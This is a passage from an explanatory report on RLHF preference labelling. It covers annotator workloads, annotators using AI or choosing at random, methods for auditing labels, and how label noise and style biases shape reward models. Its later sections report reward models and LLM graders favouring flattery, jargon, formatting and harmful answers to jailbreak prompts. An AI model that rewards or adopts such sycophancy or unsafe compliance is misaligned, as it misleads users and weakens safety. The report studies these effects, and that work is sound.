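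| Time | 69% had a target time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately |
| Quality metrics | 50% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear |
| Pay | The median was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid while waiting for tasks |
| Training | 36% called it ineffective, 49% moderately effective and 15% highly effective |

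The report's summary also states that 87% of respondents were "regularly" assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. That appears to be everyone except the 13% who answered "never", and it includes people who said it happened about once a month. Forty-six percent said it happened several times a week or more.

The interviews help explain how these conditions could lead annotators to depart from guidelines. A worker for the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $15 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.25, so an annotator who takes fifteen minutes to do it properly earns $5 an hour. A former worker for Outlier, another platform, had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Under such limits, annotators very likely judge accuracy by how an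 answer sounds.

More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. Doing so may be better than guessing, but it could leave the longest and hardest answers mostly to people willing to rush.

Unclear metrics also keep annotators from learning from rejected work, because they don't know why the reviewer rejected it. The former Outlier worker, a business expert, said that a non-expert marked down their work and that managers preferred annotators to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. If the reviewer was wrong, this teaches annotators to match the reviewer instead of the guideline.

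In other cases, the instructions discouraged careful work. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who approves a medical answer with the wrong dosage because its introduction is clear may therefore be following instructions.

All this makes careless labelling plausible, but the report didn't examine any labels. It doesn't compare error rates between workers with short and long time limits, or between well-paid and badly paid workers. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, but the report didn't measure this.

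### Annotators who use AI

Some annotators save time by asking a language model. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, then rating and critiquing the replies. Part of their job was to make the model less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work.

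The second article draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two said people had been fired for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

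The dismissals are good evidence that the practice exists and that vendors punish it, but they don't show how common it is. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so even dozens of dismissals could be well under 1% of them, though that figure leaves out anyone who wasn't caught.

Researchers have measured AI use among crowdworkers who write text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they had used one for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed AI-written responses. That figure counts researchers who noticed any such responses, so it doesn't show what share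 of workers use AI. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

None of these figures is about preference labels, where the rate could be lower. Choosing between two answers takes only a click, so an annotator saves less effort by asking a model, unless the project also requires a written justification. But AI use is harder to notice in a bare label, which has no writing style to examine. The researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast responses to detect it.

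An annotator who copies a model's rating is in effect submitting an LLM grader's label as a human one. That label might be more accurate than the annotator's own, but if many annotators consult the same model, they will make the same mistakes and agree with one another more often. Some raters were apparently told to do this. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated Google's models for the vendor GlobalLogic, as saying that raters who didn't know something were told to "just ask Gemini" instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini consistently gets a fact wrong, a rater who uses Gemini to check its own answer is likely to approve the error.

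### Choosing at random, or choosing the worst

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and who said they either paid no attention and chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

This is a single anonymous account, and none of the sources here measure how often annotators deliberately mislabel. The contractor's doubt is reasonable if such people are rare. Suppose annotators are normally right 80% of the time. If one in a hundred chose at random instead, overall accuracy would fall to 79.7%, and if that person always picked the worse answer, it would fall to 79.2%. The damage could be greater on a specialised project where a few people produce most of the labels, or where only one person labels each comparison.

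Repeat tests, in which annotators label the same comparison twice, would catch only some of this behaviour. Someone who chooses at random between two answers will contradict themselves about half the time. But a saboteur who reads carefully and always picks the worse answer may be perfectly consistent, and so may someone who pastes every comparison into the same language model. To identify the saboteur, a project has to compare their labels with reference labels. This check may still miss the annotator who uses AI if the model's labels are usually right.

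## How departures are detected

A company that suspects its labels depart from its guideline can have experts check a sample. It can also look for patterns in the labels it already has, which is cheaper but leaves more doubt about what the patterns mean.

### Auditing a random sample

In a direct audit, experts who know the guideline well relabel a random sample of the company's comparisons without seeing the original labels, which could sway them. The share of comparisons on which the experts disagree with the annotators is an estimate of the departure rate.

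The size of the sample depends on the departure rate the company expects, p, and the margin of error it can accept, e. At 95% confidence, the audit needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Suppose the company expects a rate of about 20% and wants to estimate it to within 4 percentage points. Then n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0016, or about 385 items. Halving the margin to 2 points would take about 1,540. The size of the dataset hardly matters, since an audit of only 40,000 comparisons would still take 381. But the margin applies only to the sample as a whole. If 50 of the 385 items come from one vendor, the margin for that vendor is about 11 points.

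Experts make mistakes too, and these usually inflate the measured departure rate. If annotators depart on a share d of two-way comparisons and the expert independently errs on a share q, the annotators and the expert will disagree on d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q of them. OpenAI's researchers probably erred on about 16% of comparisons in 2020, judging by how often they agreed with one another. At that error rate, a true departure rate of 20% would look like about 30%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which analyses human audits of model outputs, points out that if the auditors' reliability is unknown, one label per item is generally not enough to work out the true rate. At least some items therefore need two experts, who label them independently and then settle their disagreements.

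*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) describes an audit of this kind at Amazon Web Services. In-house annotators scored model answers on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. A second team, with more expertise and training on the guidelines, scored a random 210 of the same answers. Measured against the second team's scores, the annotators' accuracy averaged 91% and was above 84% on every criterion. With 210 items, the margin of error on each criterion is about 4 or 5 percentage points.

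Chance-corrected agreement among the annotators was only 0.28, which seems inconsistent with 91% accuracy. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low agreement to skewed scores, and report that all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. But the skew also makes the 91% less impressive, because if 85% of answers deserve the top mark, someone who gives every answer the top mark will be right 85% of the time. A more informative measure would be how often annotators caught the answers that deserved a low score.

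The formula for the margin of error assumes that auditors fixed the sample size in advance. If they instead recalculate the margin after every item and stop when the result looks clear, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Its main data are 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. To estimate the share of wrong species labels within 2 points, an existing method typically needed 4,021 expert checks, while the paper's method needed 603.

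The method predicts which groups of records have the most uncertain labels, samples those groups more heavily, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A company could group comparisons by vendor, type of prompt or difference in response length. The method might save less here than it did for the wildlife records, where mistakes clustered strongly at particular cameras.

The company also has to compare departure rates between different kinds of pairs, because the overall rate doesn't show whether departures are systematic. Suppose the experts favour the longer answer in 200 of the 385 pairs and the shorter answer in the other 185. Annotators depart from the experts' label on 20 pairs (10%) in the first group and 57 (31%) in the second, which gives an overall rate of 20%. Random error alone would very rarely produce such a large gap between the groups.

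### Hidden test items

Experts can't check enough of each annotator's work to judge everyone individually. Many projects therefore mix in hidden test items with known labels, often called gold questions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues made theirs by altering answers to deserve a low score on a particular criterion. They removed annotators who failed repeatedly and had others redo the work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test items for preference labelling should have near-certain answers and look like the other items. If reasonable people would split evenly over a pair, a wrong answer isn't evidence of low effort. If an item stands out, annotators can pay attention to it and rush the rest. The researchers select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident and suggest having experts filter them. In most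 of the six datasets they tested, the reward model's preferences matched over 90% of the human labels on the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest.

An experiment with 90 annotators compared realistic test items with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". In each condition, the researchers compared the accuracy of annotators who passed every test item with that of annotators who failed at least one, using the remaining items. The gap was larger when the test items were realistic.

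Such items work well for detecting carelessness. An annotator who chooses at random has about a 0.1% chance of getting ten of them right, and one who reads half the items and guesses on the rest has about a 6% chance. But an attentive annotator who favours long answers will probably pass, because one answer in each item is so clearly better that the bias rarely changes the choice.

Using a reward model to choose the test items could make this worse. If the model has learned to favour longer answers, it will tend to be most confident about pairs where the better answer is also longer. An annotator who always picked the longer answer would then do very well on the test.

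A project can write items that test for a shared bias, such as a short correct answer paired with a long, confident answer that contains an error. But if most annotators have the bias, most will fail the item, and the project may conclude that it is faulty and drop it. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) distinguishes careless or malicious workers, whom gold questions help identify, from workers prejudiced against a demographic group. To detect prejudice, it proposes counterfactual queries, which test whether changing the group changes the worker's label. Adding padding to an otherwise identical answer would similarly test for a length bias.

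In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), the researchers used gold questions to catch careless ratings, and rejected 38.8% of submissions as a result. The participants they accepted then passed a second hidden set 97.5% of the time. After testing 26 workers with a history of suspicious behaviour, the researchers also recommended checking that a file's metadata doesn't reveal the expected answer.

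Annotators can also learn to recognise test items that a project reuses too often. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, such as 20 test items for 400 labels. Liu and colleagues suggest between a few tens and a hundred.

In their mathematical analysis, adding test items helps less than it would if annotators' effort were fixed. If a bonus depends on passing the test, a longer test lets annotators predict more reliably how much effort will be enough, so they can cut their effort to just above that level. Under the best payment scheme, the variance of the test result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items, so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. With fixed effort,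 the variance would shrink exponentially.

Repeat-item tests, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, have the same blind spot as ordinary gold questions.

### Inferring the criteria from the choices

Many preference datasets contain little more than prompts, answers and labels, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes. They don't say why annotators chose as they did, but an analyst can estimate which qualities their choices followed. The analyst measures how the two answers in each pair differ and fits a logistic regression:

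P(A chosen) = σ(w₁ × difference in accuracy + w₂ × difference in length + …)

Each weight shows how strongly the choices follow one feature when the others are equal. The analyst can compare the weights with the guideline's priorities. For example, the HelpSteer3-Preference guideline discounts length, so the length weight, w₂, should be close to zero. If it were 0.5 for each standard deviation of length, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 62% of comparisons that were otherwise tied.

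In what psychologists call policy capturing, researchers have people judge many cases with varying cues, estimate how much weight each cue received, and compare those weights with the ones people say they used. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) traces the method to Kenneth Hammond's 1955 work on how a judge uses observable cues to infer qualities that can't be observed directly. Studies since 1971 have found that the two sets of weights match only partly, which is a reason not to rely on annotators' own accounts of whether they followed a guideline.

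Chen and colleagues applied the method to PRISM, in which participants first said how important various qualities were to them and then rated answers from 21 models. The analysis covers 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people and compares only answers to the same prompt. Length had the largest weight, although the survey did not ask about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. The difference was 3.7 points for similarity to the prompt, used to measure relevance, and almost zero for cautious phrases, used to measure safety.

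Some of the weight on length may reflect information that the other features didn't capture, because the measures were poor. For instance, the stand-in for factual content was the density of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relationship with how factual and informative participants thought an answer was. Length predicted those judgments better. The results therefore don't establish that people say they care about facts and safety but really reward length.

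The researchers also tested whether people who said a quality mattered more to them gave it more weight. With the text measures, the average effect was zero. When they instead measured each quality by other participants' ratings of the model that wrote the answer, they found a clear effect. A company comparing weights with its guideline could easily mistake the effect of a bad measure for a departure. It would be safer to have experts score each answer on the actual criteria, at least for the pairs in the audit.

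Policy capturing also needs many labels from each person. PRISM participants typically had only six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's data in half and estimated that person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Six conversations per person are enough to describe the whole group, but not to identify which individuals favour long answers.

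The weights can also differ between datasets. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights for 87 attributes, and verbosity had a positive weight in one preference dataset and a negative weight in another. The paper also applies the method to LLM graders, one of which gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The same regression works on a reward model's scores.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

An ordinary regression can only find influences the analyst thought to measure. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the features automatically.

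A standard model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The method subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how they differ. A second model, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for any one pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

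The features are only numbers at this stage, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model uses it to label 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

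Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to annotators' choices, controlling for the difference in word count. The result is a change in win rate, which is how much more often an answer wins when it has the feature than when the other answer has it. The regression tests the features one at a time, so it can attribute the same effect to each of two overlapping features.

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well these features predict the labels. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first answer won than to a random pair in which it lost, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same labels. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

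The average covers a wide range, from 93% on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The list of features therefore leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. Some of what is missing may depend on the prompt, which the method ignores. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method is therefore better suited to finding departures on style, tone and refusals than on accuracy.

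Part of the Community Alignment dataset includes annotators' written reasons, which the method never used. An LLM grader compared 5,000 of these reasons with the features active in the same pair. At least one feature matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the grader used four random inactive features instead.

This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but it doesn't confirm the weights. The grader ignored direction, so a feature about avoiding AI as a topic would match even if the annotator praised the discussion of AI. Active features also describe how the two answers differ, which annotators would naturally mention. In a separate check, three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 of the most predictive features. By majority vote, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

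The table shows some of the main findings.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
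| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

Any of these is a departure only if it conflicts with the annotators' instructions. LMArena voters had no guideline, so their dislike of refusals isn't a departure. Anthropic's crowdworkers were told to reward honesty. Their dislike of uncertainty would conflict with that instruction if the model really didn't know the answer, but not if it was dodging an easy question. The regression can't separate these cases, so someone would have to read the pairs.

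Averages can also hide disagreement between annotators. Prose had the most negative effect in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred it to lists. If the guideline had a rule on formatting, these annotators could be the ones following it.

### Relabelling the refusals

To test whether the features could help clean up a dataset, Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the LMArena feature for refusals was strongest. Typically, one model had refused a toxic request, the other had complied, and voters had chosen the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the relabeled data.

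On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the reward model trained on the original votes had been favoring unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

The same corrections changed LMArena's ranking of language models. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Elo, the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

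This is strong evidence that the method found labels that matter for safety, but weaker evidence that it can find departures in general, because the refusals were easy to recognise and the researchers already knew which answer they wanted to win. For a feature such as directness, the guideline may support only some of the labels, so reversing all of them could add mistakes.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

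An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), produces written rules instead of numerical features. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a list of principles called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the preference labels and looks for a constitution that would lead a language model to reproduce them.

A language model receives one pair of answers at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, labelling which answer the rule favours or marking the rule as not relevant. The rules that best predict the annotators' labels make up the constitution. The method normally drops rules that apply to less than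 10% of pairs.

Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of ordinary human preferences to check that the method can recover preferences that differ from a language model's own. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels when asked only for the better answer. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on new pairs. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the same constitution and did no better than chance, so a failure to reproduce labels can result from how well the model applies the rules.

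The researchers also used the method to look for biases. A rule favouring numbered lists picked the winner in 62% to 73% of the pairs where it was relevant, depending on the dataset. A rule favouring "overly lengthy" answers picked the winner in 57% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 58% of PRISM pairs. But the model applying that rule treated it as relevant to 97% of pairs, and it's unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long answer. The model probably just chose the longer answer, so the result shows a preference for longer answers but doesn't establish one for overly long answers.

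Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using the top ten features or rules for each dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 rules. When they put both sets into the same regression, 34 features and 21 rules were still significant, so each method captured something the other missed. The rules did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, by eight to four.

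The rules also tended to be more general, such as preferring creative and clear answers. In this comparison they missed LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe answers and for formatting. The limit of ten rules may explain why they missed formatting, since Findeis and colleagues had found the preference for numbered lists in votes from the same site. The rules have the advantage that a company can compare them with its own written guideline and look for contradictions.

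### Correlation and cause

Neither method shows why annotators made a choice. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost far more often, but three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer suggested renting or buying second-hand. Annotators may have been penalising irrelevance, as most guidelines would recommend.

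Several explanations can also fit the same labels equally well. If answers with lists are usually better organised, a rule about lists and a rule about organisation will predict nearly the same winners. Controlling for length doesn't solve this, because length is only one of many things that may vary with a feature.

Records of how annotators read can add some evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' reading as they compared two answers. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, and going back and forth between the answers was more common among those who disagreed. Such records could show that an annotator never reached a paragraph containing an error, but not which answer they would have chosen if they had read it.

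Only an experiment that changes one feature at a time can establish what causes a pattern in the labels, but a company may not need to know the cause before it acts. A reward model can learn the pattern whether or not annotators intended it, as Movva and colleagues and Findeis and colleagues both recognise in different ways. The company can also use the pattern to choose which pairs to send to experts, who can judge whether the guideline supports the labels.

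### Preferences a dataset can't reveal

Annotators can express a preference for a quality such as accuracy only if the answers they compare differ in it. If both answers in every pair are equally accurate, the regression will fit the labels equally well whatever weight it gives to accuracy, so the analyst can't tell whether annotators care about accuracy more than anything else or not at all. If only a few pairs differ in accuracy, the analyst can estimate the weight, but with a wide margin of error.

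The way a project generates its answers therefore limits what researchers can learn from it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. An analyst comparing the two datasets could easily mistake this difference in the answers for a difference between the annotators.

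A company can check for such gaps before it pays for any labels, because the first two steps of the method use only the answers. It should also check which features vary together. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one, for example, the company can't tell from the labels which quality annotators were rewarding. To find out whether annotators put accuracy first, it has to include pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate.

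## What reward models learn from labels that depart from the guideline

The effect of departures from the guideline depends mainly on whether they favour a particular kind of answer. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so some departures nearly cancel out in training, while others affect how the model scores answers. A company therefore can't judge how much departures matter just by finding them in the labels.

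### Random errors

Suppose annotators who made no slips would choose answer A over answer B with probability σ(Δr), where Δr is A's lead in score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Now suppose each label flips with probability ε, whatever the answers are like. A label can favour A because the annotator meant A and the label didn't flip, or because the annotator meant B and it did:

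P(label favours A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δr) + ε(1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δr)

If ε is below 0.5, this probability is above 0.5 exactly when σ(Δr) is. The better answer is still labeled as preferred more than half the time, so a reward model trained on enough data still ranks it first.

Label errors shrink the better answer's lead. With an error rate ε of 0.2, an answer that should win 95% of the time wins only 77%, and its lead falls from 2.9 points to 1.2. However good the answer is, its lead over any one rival can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), about 1.4 points here. For closely matched answers, a label with this error rate also carries only (1 − 2ε)², or 36%, of the information of a clean one, so the company needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision.

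Experimental results broadly match the formula. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the labels in HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of rated answers, with random ones and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them, where guessing gives 50%. A random label is right about half the time, so making half the labels random flips only about a quarter of them.

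Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and trained two small reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped, the smaller model was still right more than 61% of the time. The average score lead shrank much sooner, halving at 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula gives roughly similar halving points, about 15% for clear pairs and 25% for close ones. A company that tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

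### Errors that cluster

A constant ε is a simplification. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that errors in preference data typically depend on the item, and that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If each pair's error rate stays below one half, uneven errors don't reverse the majority on any pair. But a reward model fits all pairs with one set of parameters, so errors in one part of the data can affect scores elsewhere.

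*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates labels that are more likely to be flipped on pairs that score high on a feature unrelated to true quality. When the features had a bell-shaped distribution, the fitted weights still pointed in the right direction, as they did under random flips. This result depended on the shape of the distribution, so it may not hold for real answers.

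Wu also tested clustered errors by flipping all the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair moves the scores more than a wrong label on a close one. Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

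The test is also harsher than ordinary confusion would be, because annotators who can't tell two answers apart will pick the worse one only about half the time. To get nearly all the close pairs wrong, they would need a shared reason for choosing the worse answer, such as a preference for the longer one.

### A shared preference for style

Let g measure how well an answer meets the guideline and s measure its style, such as its length, formatting or confident tone. If annotators respond to both, then

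P(A chosen) = σ(w_g Δg + w_s Δs)

where Δg and Δs are A's leads on the two measures and w_g and w_s are the weights annotators give them. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with r = w_g g + w_s s as the score. A reward model can therefore fit these labels perfectly, and with enough varied comparisons, training recovers both weights. Nothing in the loss distinguishes the weight the company wanted from the one it didn't.

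Suppose w_g is 1 and w_s is 0.5. Answer A is slightly worse by the guideline, with Δg = −0.4, but much more polished, with Δs = 2. Its score lead is −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the worse answer wins about 65% of the time.

Taking the majority vote of three such annotators raises the worse answer's share of wins from 65% to 71%. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same annotators doesn't reveal the problem. On pairs like this one, a reward model that had learned the style preference would match 65% of the held-out labels, while one that followed the guideline would match only 35%.

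Random errors shrink the fitted weights on accuracy and style by about the same factor, so the balance between them stays roughly the same. Skipping a difficult check changes that balance. Suppose annotators always notice style but check the facts only half the time. For closely matched answers, the weight on accuracy falls by about half and the weight on style stays the same. Annotators with no special liking for style can therefore produce a reward model that overvalues it, because they check the facts less often than the guideline requires.

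### Annotators who follow different standards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied labels that depend on information the reward model never receives, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind. They call this information hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a score used in a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers.

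The blend is harmless when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value. If annotators follow different standards, the ranking can differ considerably from that order.

Suppose annotators rank three answers to one prompt. Answer A is accurate but plain, B has a small error and excellent formatting, and C has a serious error and good formatting. Of the annotators, 60% follow the guideline and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% judge by formatting and rank them B, C, A.

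| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives answer B the highest score, although most annotators follow the guideline and prefer answer A to B. B's score is higher because annotators always prefer it to answer C. Without C in the dataset, A would score highest, so the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the company asked annotators to compare.

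Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, US financial aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score answers lower for mentioning the grant, even though a minority of students badly need that information. The researchers proved that no method can always recover how much people value an answer on average from comparisons alone.

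The experiment used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged about half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. Then they used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
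|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. An annotator could have followed the instructions on every comparison and still contributed to this result. The company has a written rule for each half of the data but none for the trade-off between them, which is determined by the mix of comparisons.

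The choice of training pairs can also change which criteria a reward model learns. In an early experiment, Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on different sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data and compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The scores of a model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement had a rank correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.51 with relevance. For a model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.74. The training sets were small, so the exact figures may not replicate. But the annotators had worked under the same guideline throughout, which suggests that keeping only high-agreement pairs can change how much weight a reward model gives to each of the guideline's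 criteria.

### Reward models compared with people

The derivations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested real reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness.

A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be in both. They made 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork.

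The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time.

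The gap between the 65.5% preference and the models' 89.5% doesn't show that the models exaggerated the preference, because the two numbers aren't comparable. If a structured answer should win 65.5% of the time, a reward model that learns this exactly will score it about 0.64 points higher. When two answers are otherwise identical, the structured one will have that lead in every pair, so the model will favour it 100% of the time. People also favoured the structured versions about as much as the reward models did, and structure had the lowest rate of conflict, at roughly 13% to 15%.

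Jargon and vagueness are better evidence of a problem, because the reward models favoured them far more often than people did. A likely reason the models favoured jargon is that technical terms often accompany real knowledge in ordinary answers. A reward model that can't separate the two will score answers higher for the terms alone, whereas people can see that a rewritten answer adds only jargon.

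The results for agreement with the user are more reassuring. People favoured the flattering version about 50% of the time, and reward models favoured it about as often. The LLM graders in the same study favoured it 75% to 85% of the time.

The study can't trace these habits to particular annotators. The people who judged the controlled pairs didn't produce the training labels, and the Skywork collection mixes human labels with synthetic comparisons. The judges also didn't work under a detailed guideline, so their majority vote isn't a reference label. An experiment that deliberately changes the labels gives stronger evidence of what causes the habits.

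### Training on deliberately biased labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that winning answers in Chatbot Arena contained more lists and bold text. They then took comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and removed all those containing the format they were testing. In their place, they added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format and the formatted one always won. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs per format.

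| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version favoured | List version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

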